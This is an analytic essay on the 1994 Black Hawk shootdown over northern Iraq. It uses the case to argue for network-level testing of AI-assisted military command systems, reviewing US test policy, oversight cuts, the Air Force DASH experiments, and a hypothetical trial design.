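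The real share of dangerous hours is unknown. Leveson writes in one place that the helicopters normally flew only in the boundary areas of the no-fly zone, but in another that they had frequently flown as far as Irbil during the previous three years. She also reports that they often entered the zone before the AWACS and the fighters arrived. If the longer trips were common, the dangerous situation may have filled more than 1 percent of the hours, and the record would be somewhat better evidence than in the illustration.

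Commanders could have found this out by keeping a log of encounters like those the helicopter pilots complained about in October 1993. The log would also have shown how often the operation relied on its last few safeguards.

Leveson cites a study of steelmaking in which 67 percent of damaging technical incidents happened where two groups worked on the same thing, although such areas were only a small part of the work. Steelmaking differs from air operations, but the finding is a reason to look at the hours when groups work together instead of at all hours combined.

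The bound also assumes that the accident rate stayed the same for three years. But the operation was slowly losing its coordination, so the early safe hours are poor evidence of how safe the later ones were.

### Six conditions and 64 cases

A tester can create a dangerous situation instead of waiting for one. With the invented numbers for the five safeguards, testing under ordinary conditions would take about 4,800 days to give a 95 percent chance of seeing all five fail together. If the tester created the shared condition every time, about 95 runs would give the same chance. But the tester first has to know which condition to create, and the accident seems to have needed several at once.

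Six of them can each be reduced to a yes or a no:

- The helicopters enter the zone before the fighters.
- The fighters' schedule gives no times for them.
- The fighter and helicopter crews have no radio channel in common.
- Mountains interrupt the helicopters' signals.
- The AWACS crew stops tracking them.
- The helicopters carry extra fuel tanks.

Six yes-or-no conditions give 2⁶ = 64 possible cases. A tester with little time might choose the six runs below.

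| Run | In zone early | No times listed | No shared radio | Mountains | Not tracked | Fuel tanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 14 April | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

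The six runs include all four yes/no combinations for every pair of conditions, so the tester could truthfully report that he had tried every pair of settings. But no run has more than four of the dangerous settings, and none tests the combination that occurred on 14 April.

It is possible that the accident did not need all six. Perhaps it was enough that the helicopters were in the zone early, had no times on the fighters' schedule and were no longer tracked by the AWACS. But these six runs never combine those three conditions either. The tester could rearrange the runs to include them, but he would then miss some other combination. Six conditions have 160 possible three-way settings, and six runs can cover at most 120 of them. (These six cover 110.)

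Software testers call this pairwise testing, and they use it widely because it takes relatively little effort. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that many faults appear only when two or more values occur together. For instance, a router may fail only when it is using a particular protocol and traffic also exceeds a certain rate. The guide also describes programs that run for months without trouble, then fail when many new users bring in a combination of values that had never occurred before. Provide Comfort may likewise have had a clean record because a dangerous combination had not yet occurred.

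The guide's data come from software failures in several fields. In one NASA application, 67 percent of the failures needed only one value to trigger them, 93 percent needed no more than two, and 98 percent no more than three. Across all the fields studied, no failure needed more than six. Kuhn and colleagues conclude that pairwise testing may miss 10 to 40 percent of faults or more and is not sufficient for mission-critical software.

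The limit of six helps when testing a program with hundreds of settings, because covering every six-way combination takes far fewer runs than trying everything. But the example above has only six conditions, so testers would still have to run all 64 cases.

It is also uncertain how far these findings apply to aircrews. A program usually does the same thing each time it gets the same input, but a controller who notices a friendly reply in one run may miss it in the next, so each case would need several runs. A tester also has to think of the right conditions beforehand. Few people in early 1994 would have listed fuel tanks, and even 20 yes-or-no conditions combine into more than a million cases.

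An easier first step is to find out what earlier exercises covered. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, describes ways to measure the share of combinations that any set of tests includes, even if nobody designed the tests for that purpose. A planner at Incirlik could have checked past exercises and flight logs this way, and might have found that crews had practiced with helicopters and practiced searching the zone, but had never practiced both together without warning.

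### The operation changed faster than anyone could test it

At one run a day, the 64 cases would take about two months. AWACS crews rotated roughly every 30 days and F-15 pilots every six to eight weeks, so the tester would finish with different people from those he started with.

The procedures changed too, partly through practical drift and partly through asynchronous evolution. A test in the last months before the shootdown could have been especially misleading. A full exercise in December 1993 might well have gone smoothly because the staff member was still coordinating the helicopter flights, but its results would have been out of date within weeks.

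Leveson gives a medical example of the same problem. The designers of a pacemaker assumed that doctors would program it while an adult patient lay quietly in the office. Doctors later began to use such devices in children, and the original safety analysis no longer applied, although the device had not changed. Someone has to write down the testers' assumptions so that people can tell when a test result no longer applies. In Provide Comfort, those assumptions might have included "a staff officer passes on the helicopter times" and "helicopters stay near Zakhu".

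### Which kind of test could have found each problem?

In a bench test, technicians examine equipment on the ground. In a crew simulator, one crew works through an invented mission. In a joint exercise, real units from both services fly together. Monitoring means comparing what people do in live operations with what others assume they do. The table gives the simplest of these four methods that could plausibly have revealed each problem, though the sorting is a matter of judgment.

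| Condition in 1994 | Simplest adequate test | What it would have had to include |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter and helicopter radios could not work together as the crews used them | Bench test | Both services' radios on the same bench, with their usual settings |
| Pilots had not learned to recognize a Black Hawk with fuel tanks from above | Crew simulator | Brief views from above, with the tanks on |
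| AWACS crew removed the helicopters' symbol after their signals faded | Crew simulator | Helicopters that disappear behind mountains and come back |
| Controllers and surveillance staff each left unknown aircraft to the other | Crew simulator | A full crew and an unknown aircraft inside the zone |
| Helicopter crews kept the outside code and frequency | Joint exercise | Each unit working from its own copy of the orders |
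| AWACS crew did not know the helicopter crews' code names for places | Joint exercise | Real helicopter crews reporting a real route |
| Fighter pilots did not know that helicopters could enter first | Joint exercise | Helicopters in the zone, with no warning to the pilots |
| F-15 pilots lacked the helicopter times that F-16 pilots had | Monitoring | A comparison of the papers each squadron carried |
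| Nobody had formally taken over the coordinating officer's duties | Monitoring | A check on who was doing each job |
| F-15 pilots were slow to obey the Airborne Command Element | Monitoring | Follow-up after each disputed intercept |
| Fighters got no lasting IFF reply | Unknown | The cause remains unexplained |

Only the radio problem belongs in the first group, and even that would not have shown up if technicians had tested each radio separately. They would have had to test the radios together.

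The AWACS crew's simulator session could have revealed more, but it left out the Black Hawks, and a simulator can only test the situations its designers include.

A joint exercise might also have hidden the missing helicopter times. Its organizers would normally give every unit a complete list of participants for safety. The F-15 pilots would then have known about the Black Hawks, and the exercise would have lacked the shared condition behind the real accident. The pilots' haste would also have been hard to reproduce, since an exercise offers no chance of a real combat victory.

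### Would a competent integration test have been enough?

An engineer could reasonably object that these are arguments against poor testing, since any competent organization tests its parts together before relying on them. Two F-15s, two Black Hawks and an AWACS could have flown together for a morning over eastern Turkey with their normal orders and radios, and the F-15 and Black Hawk crews would soon have found that they could not talk to each other.

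Much of this objection is right. Such a test would very likely have exposed the radio problem and might have exposed the different codes. Fixing the radios alone could have saved the helicopters. Anyone who makes this objection also accepts that testing each part separately was not enough.

But the test would have had to be unusually good. The organizers would have had to keep the fighter pilots from knowing about the helicopters, which is risky even with unarmed aircraft, and repeat the test as crews and procedures changed. It would still have missed some things. Leveson reports that investigators staged reenactments with the same F-15s and other Black Hawks but could not explain the missing Mode IV reply. The investigators knew exactly what they were looking for, and an earlier tester would not have.

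Somebody would also have had to take responsibility for the test. Leveson describes the loss of a Milstar military satellite after its launch vehicle received wrong values from a software tape. Nobody had tested the software with the actual tape, because each group assumed that another was doing it. In Provide Comfort, the task force commander would have been responsible for testing the coordination, but thought it already worked and so had little reason to order a test.

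In a sense, the operation itself had also served as an integration test for three years, with the real aircraft, crews and orders. The clearest warning it produced was the helicopter pilots' complaint about the radios, which commanders did not act on in time.

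## How should command networks that use AI be tested in light of this case?

In 1994, people had to work out what most of the symbols on the AWACS displays meant. AI now does part of that work in military command networks, which are the sensors, computers, radios and crews through which commanders direct their forces. The Black Hawk case is a reason to test this software together with the people who use it and with every unit that could shoot, give a warning or become a target. US rules only partly require this.

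### What does AI do in a command network?

A command network keeps a record, called a track, of each object its sensors detect. Software merges tracks that it classifies as the same object. It can also propose an identity for the object, such as "friendly helicopter", and rank possible responses. Older systems did some of this with fixed rules, as the Patriot computer did in 2003. Newer tools use models trained on data, which handle messy information better but are harder to predict.

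Armed forces already use some of these tools in war. Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, combines reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and allied intelligence. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from CSIS, a Washington research institute, Delta also keeps drones out of each other's way, helps tell friend from foe and uses AI to analyze live video. The nearest American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, which the Deputy Secretary of Defense made a formal program in March 2026. Maven was designed for intelligence and targeting, not for keeping aircraft apart.

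US forces also used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, according to a Washington Post story cited in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's article *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*. That is about one target every minute and a half, but the figure does not show how carefully anyone checked the targets.

The public findings on the 1994, 2003 and 2024 shootdowns do not attribute them to AI, so applying those findings to command networks that use AI relies partly on analogy.

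### Which weaknesses of 1994 could return?

After the helicopters' signals faded at 11:12, the AWACS computer kept moving their symbol forward. Suppose the crew had left the symbol alone, and merging software had to decide at 11:23, using only position, whether the returning signals belonged to it. At 130 knots, the symbol would have moved about 24 nautical miles in those 11 minutes. If the valley had taken the helicopters 30 degrees off the symbol's path, they would have been about 12 nautical miles from the symbol.

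Software that accepted matches only within 5 nautical miles would have shown the helicopters as new, unknown aircraft. A 15-nautical-mile limit would have kept the friendly label, but it might also have put it on an Iraqi helicopter in the next valley. Neither setting is a defect, and which one is safer depends on what the controllers and pilots do when they see "unknown". Testers can't learn that by testing the software alone.

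A trained model may not have a single distance limit that an engineer can look up. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that "black box" components lead to unknown performance in untested situations.

The table separates what people have observed from what is still analogy.

| Weakness in 1994 | Possible counterpart with AI | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
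| The AWACS crew removed a symbol because its position was doubtful | Software drops a friendly track or keeps an outdated one | USS Gettysburg's conventional systems had stale IFF data and unmatched tracks; for AI, analogy |
| F-16 pilots had the helicopter times and F-15 pilots did not | Tools in different units use different data and recommend actions from different pictures | The US services are building separate command software; that this will cause friendly fire is analogy |
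| The Army's copy of the daily order lacked the second Mode I code | One unit's model gets an update that another unit's does not | Analogy |
| AWACS crews fell into the habit of leaving helicopters with the enroute controller | Crews stop checking a tool that is usually right | Operators' trust grew during an Air Force trial; that they will stop checking is analogy |
| The F-15 pilots could take several people's silence as separate evidence | Software and its user both count the same missing signal | This probably happened with Patriot in 2003; for trained models, analogy |

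The evidence for separate pictures is fairly strong. CSIS reports that the Marine Corps, Navy, Air Force and Army are each building their own software on top of Maven or beside it. Drone manufacturers add control systems designed for their own drones. In May 2026 the Army brought contractors to Fort Carson in Colorado to make their systems exchange data, which suggests that many of them still could not.

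AI may make it harder to notice when the same evidence is counted twice. Suppose a model flags an aircraft as hostile partly because no friendly flight is on the schedule. If a controller then checks the same schedule, finds no friendly flight and agrees, his check is not independent. He could know this only if the tool showed which information it had used.

### What do US rules require?

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also calls for realistic testing, including a search for unexpected behavior, and for new tests after a system changes. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but Segye Ilbo reported that the department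 had not published a new version by late that month.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. CSIS argues that this definition could include command software but that people still apply it mainly to drones and munitions, and it wants the update to cover the software explicitly. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favors tighter definitions within the existing framework. Even the wider definition might leave out a tool that only labels an aircraft as probably hostile, though such a tool could still cause a shootdown if a controller believed the label.

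The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.89* (2020) requires planners to include developmental tests with "actual operators performing end-to-end scenarios". These tests take place while a system is still being built. The department's *DoDM 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. These tests check whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions.

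The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends testing for emergent behavior, which appears only when parts interact, and for calibrated trust, meaning that people rely on a tool as much as it deserves. But the department's September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems describes its measures of how people and autonomous systems work together as "not yet comprehensive or mature". Testers therefore have no settled way to measure what they are advised to examine.

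Together, these documents call for tests with real operators, but mostly for individual systems or programs. None of the provisions described here clearly makes anyone responsible for testing several services' systems and crews as one network.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that, if enacted, would turn the directive's review process into law and set criteria for testing. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would also create a repository for failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Provide Comfort had nothing like this for the helicopter pilots' complaints about fighters locking radar onto them.

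### Who would check the tests?

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees operational testing, while the services' own test agencies run most of it. In May 2025 the Defense Secretary ordered the director's office to cut its authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30. The office had recovered to 45 by September 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The number of programs it oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, and it was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programs on a fast-track route for new weapons.

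These figures come from *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional office that also reviewed the shootdown, under an earlier name. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes the audit's conclusion that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight". Some programs left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests or cancellation, and GAO identified a risk but did not find a weapon that had reached troops with a hidden fault.

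The reorganization also eliminated the directorate that covered space, missile defense and "net-centric" systems, meaning those that depend on networks. New units for cyber and space may have taken over part of its work. The cut is still worrying, because when each program has its own testers, they can miss a network problem that lies between programs. Provide Comfort abolished the post that coordinated helicopters with other aircraft, and the damage became obvious only years later. This is only an analogy, but it is a reason to ask exactly who now does the directorate's work.

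Outsiders will also find it harder to check. In August 2026 two members of Congress protested after the office put its annual reports, which the law requires it to publish, behind a login that requires a Defense Department card. A defense official said that adversaries could use AI to assemble a profile of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That danger is real, but the restriction also deprives allied forces and outside researchers of a source of warnings.

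On 30 September 2026 the US Defense Secretary created Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to a new command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, one task force would handle operational testing, training and deployment. Combining these jobs could make tests more realistic, but the people judging a system would belong to the organization that wants to use it.

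The project's leaders wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems survive. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that their letter gave no date for operational testing. Exercises could include all the tests that the Black Hawk case suggests are needed. Combat performance is weaker evidence of safety, as were Provide Comfort's three years without a major accident before the shootdown.

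### What did the DASH experiments measure?

The US Air Force has published results from the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of trials that began in mid-2025. The trials test AI aids for battle managers, whose work is much like that of the AWACS controllers. Operators and software developers work side by side so that the developers can change the tools as they go.

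*How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that in one 2025 event, two companies' systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 solutions per problem, far more than anyone could read in the time. The systems also ranked the solutions, so in practice the ranking would have determined which ones a commander looked at.

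Seven software teams took part in the third DASH experiment, six from industry and one from an Air Force innovation unit. They worked in Las Vegas with American, Canadian and British operators on "courses of action", which are sequences of steps toward a commander's goal. A typical problem was getting a bomber to its target, with refueling, reconnaissance and protection from air defenses.

The Air Force's account, *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management* (DVIDS), reports that the AI systems produced plans in less than a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes. The best system's plans were viable 97 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for people. This comparison favors the software because it sets the best of several systems against typical human performance. The account also does not give the number of trials or explain how the judges decided whether a plan was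 viable. The simulator could not fully represent weather, so staff announced effects such as airfield closures themselves.

Organizers watched for hallucinations (made-up and irrelevant outputs) and observed none. A lieutenant from an airborne control squadron said she was skeptical at first but came to trust the tools, even though some of their answers were only "about 80% solutions". Her trust may have been justified, but if the software made no such errors, the experiment could not show whether operators would have caught one. Testers could find out by secretly inserting a few wrong proposals.

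In May 2026 the Air Force held a larger, two-week experiment called MASH, which brought together Air Force and Space Force operators and AI services from earlier DASH events (Edwards, 2026, *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment*). This was a step toward testing a network, which matters because tools that work well alone can interfere with each other. The officer in charge said that early trends showed much faster decisions but that analysis was still under way (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*).

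A later DASH event put a Space Force officer in charge of a joint crew and measured the operators' workload. One participant concluded that when a joint team has common objectives and shared tools, "the integration happens naturally". That may well be true, but ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes only one crew in one testing environment, and the F-15 pilots and Black Hawk crews were not a joint team of that kind.

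The published results of the DASH experiments cover speed, plan quality, workload and trust. They include no measure of coordination between separate teams, such as how often they disagreed about where a friendly aircraft was. The experiments are useful evidence about AI as a planning aid, but they do not show whether it makes friendly fire less likely.

### What should a test include?

The Black Hawk case suggests several requirements that ordinary tests can easily miss.

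- Organizers should choose participants by asking who could shoot, who could become a target and who could warn either of them. In 1994 that would have put the Army helicopters in any test of the fighters.
- Each unit should bring its own orders, radios and software version. If everyone gets the same fresh exercise package, the test removes the mismatches it should be looking for.
- Some crews must not know what is coming. A few independent safety staff should know every aircraft's real position and be able to stop the run.
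- Testers should insert wrong and missing information, including wrong proposals from the AI tool, and record whether anyone notices.
- Some runs should have a real enemy, because a crew that never fires would get a perfect score on friendly fire.
- The person who orders the test should be senior to all the participating units and should not have to rely on them for assurance that coordination already works.

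The last requirement is there because the task force commander in 1994 wrongly believed that the coordination was working.

### One trial, worked through

A hypothetical trial in linked simulators could begin with two fighters about to search a mountainous area. Two friendly helicopters are already there, on a flight that headquarters approved that morning, too late to be included in the daily schedule. The helicopters have older radios than the fighters. The crew of a radar aircraft is working together for the first time, using an AI tool that merges tracks and proposes identities.

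Two days earlier, a software update changed the code that marks friendly helicopters. The fighters and the radar aircraft received the update, but the helicopter detachment, which gets its updates through another channel, did not. The helicopters still send the old code, which the tool no longer recognizes.

At minute 0, headquarters knows the helicopters are in the area. At minute 5, they fly behind a ridge, and the controller assumes they have landed. At minute 8, the fighter pilots detect two slow aircraft. At minute 12, the tool proposes "hostile" because it does not recognize their code and finds no scheduled flight, and the controller and the pilots accept it.

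| Member | What it takes the aircraft to be at minute 8 | At minute 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter pilots | Unknown | Hostile |
| Controller | Not there | Hostile |
| AI tool | Unknown | Hostile |
| Headquarters | Friendly | Friendly |
| Helicopter crews | Friendly | Friendly |

A simple measure of how far the pictures differ is the share of pairs of members that disagree. Five members make ten pairs. At minute 8, the pilots' picture matches the tool's, and headquarters' picture matches the helicopter crews', so the other eight pairs disagree. At minute 12, only six pairs disagree, even though the helicopters are in much greater danger.

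Testers therefore also need to compare each member's picture with what is actually happening. Three of the five members are wrong at both times, and by minute 12 the people with the weapons are wrong in the most dangerous way. A useful record would show, for each minute, how much the members disagree, how many are wrong and what the shooter believes.

The computer can easily save the tool's picture of the area. To learn what people believe is there, testers can pause the simulation, blank the screens and ask each person. The questions may make people more alert afterward, so testers should ask them at unpredictable times and leave some runs without any. A trial that saved only the tool's picture would have the same gap as the AWACS tapes, which recorded what was on the displays but not what the crew noticed.

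The other main measure is how long correct information takes to reach the shooter, from when someone other than the helicopter crews knows that the aircraft are friendly to when the fighter pilots acknowledge it. Suppose a warning from headquarters reaches the pilots at minute 14. It saves the helicopters if the pilots would have fired at minute 15, but comes two minutes too late if the AI tool helps them decide to fire at minute 12.

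Results like those from DASH should be reported with the time corrections take to reach the people who need them. Faster decisions are safer only if corrections speed up as well. In 1994 the AWACS crew knew about the helicopters when the F-15 pilots checked in at 11:05, but 25 minutes later the pilots still had not heard about them. Testers should record such a case as "never arrived" instead of leaving it out of the average.

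The organizers can include or leave out each of the four conditions, which are the unscheduled flight, the unequal equipment, the new crew and the missed update. That gives 16 cases, few enough to run them all. But a crew is new only on its first run, and after one surprise it will expect unlisted helicopters. The trial therefore needs several crews, with some runs in which nothing unusual happens and others in which the helicopters are hostile. After the runs in the simulator, the organizers could repeat the most troubling case with real, unarmed aircraft, because the simulator may not accurately reproduce the effects of mountains and radios.

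Such a trial is better at finding weaknesses than at certifying safety. After 60 runs without a mistaken attack, testers could be 95 percent confident only that mistaken attacks would happen in fewer than about 1 in 20 runs under those conditions.

### What has to happen after an update?

Testers cannot repeat the whole trial after every code change. It takes less work to save the sensor data from every run and replay it through the new software. If the tool merges the same tracks and proposes the same identities as before, the update probably has not changed that part of its behavior. If its output changes in three of 60 recordings, crews can repeat those three runs. The replay should also mix old and new versions, because units will not all update on the same day.

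A replay can't reveal changes in staffing or in how people work. Testers should therefore do new runs with the people involved whenever there is a new crew, an abolished staff post or a new shortcut, even if the software is the same. Someone should also be responsible for reporting when one of the testers' written assumptions stops being true.

In December 2025, GAO similarly recommended that the Pentagon's test policies require repeated testing, continuing input from users and digital twins, which are virtual copies of real systems. The department agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly with five.

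### Would automatic position sharing have been enough?

An engineer might say that such testing is unnecessary, because the real remedy is for every friendly aircraft to broadcast its position automatically to every other. If the lead F-15 pilot's display had shown two friendly helicopters where his radar had a contact, he would almost certainly not have attacked. The engineer would be largely right about the 1994 accident, and such a system may do more good than any test.

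But the helicopters would have needed compatible equipment and a signal that could get out of the mountains. Equipment is still uneven. Army units told CSIS they were struggling with ill-fitting versions of the Android Tactical Assault Kit, a mobile map app that soldiers use to share positions.

A system's usual reliability also affects what people conclude when it fails. In the 2003 Iraq war, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, while Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles. If position sharing had shown 99 percent of those flights, the other 410 would have had no friendly symbol on the display. If a crew had been equally likely to detect any of these flights or missiles, an object without a friendly symbol would have been a friendly aircraft about 98 percent of the time. A crew that had learned to trust the display might still assume the object was hostile, much as Gettysburg's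 crew trusted links that had failed.

The military should therefore share positions automatically and also test what crews do when a position is missing. In the worked trial, testers could switch off one helicopter's signal without telling anyone.

### Would such tests cost too much?

Flying whole formations for every test would be expensive, would take crews away from operations and could itself cause accidents. Delay can also lead to deaths. CSIS argues that Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine and that the United States cannot keep up by deliberating. The Defense Secretary took a similar position in November 2025, when he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", according to Military Times.

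But much of the work does not need extra flying. Replays need only computers and recorded data. DASH already brings operators, developers and rival tools together for two weeks at a time, and its government-owned software lets several companies' applications run in one environment. The Air Force could add to DASH a second crew with a different schedule, give one team an older software version and put an unlisted friendly flight in the scenario. This would cost far less than a new exercise.

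CSIS also wants units to use command software in training and exercises from the beginning, with systematic evaluation. Tests like these could be part of that training, so speed and safety conflict less than the objection implies. A shortage of skilled staff may be the harder problem, since the office that would review the tests has lost so many people. Commanders could limit the work by starting with networks in which one unit can fire on the aircraft of another unit it rarely trains with.

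### Is one accident enough evidence?

One accident cannot show how often networks fail this way or which condition matters most. A planner who copied every detail of 1994 into a test might spend months on fuel tanks and radio frequencies that are irrelevant to his own network. The later shootdowns add some support, but they involved faulty equipment.

Examining one part alone can't establish whether it works with the others, so there would be reason to test parts together even without this accident. The accident is more useful for choosing which situations to test first. How much testing is worth doing is a separate question, which the trials can help answer. If tests of several different networks showed that members rarely had different pictures of the situation, or that warnings nearly always arrived in time, commanders could reasonably test less often.

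The near-miss repository in the Senate draft would also help, as long as units report how many flights they made as well as what went wrong. Ten near misses in 100 shared flights would be alarming, while ten in 100,000 might justify only a few more tests.
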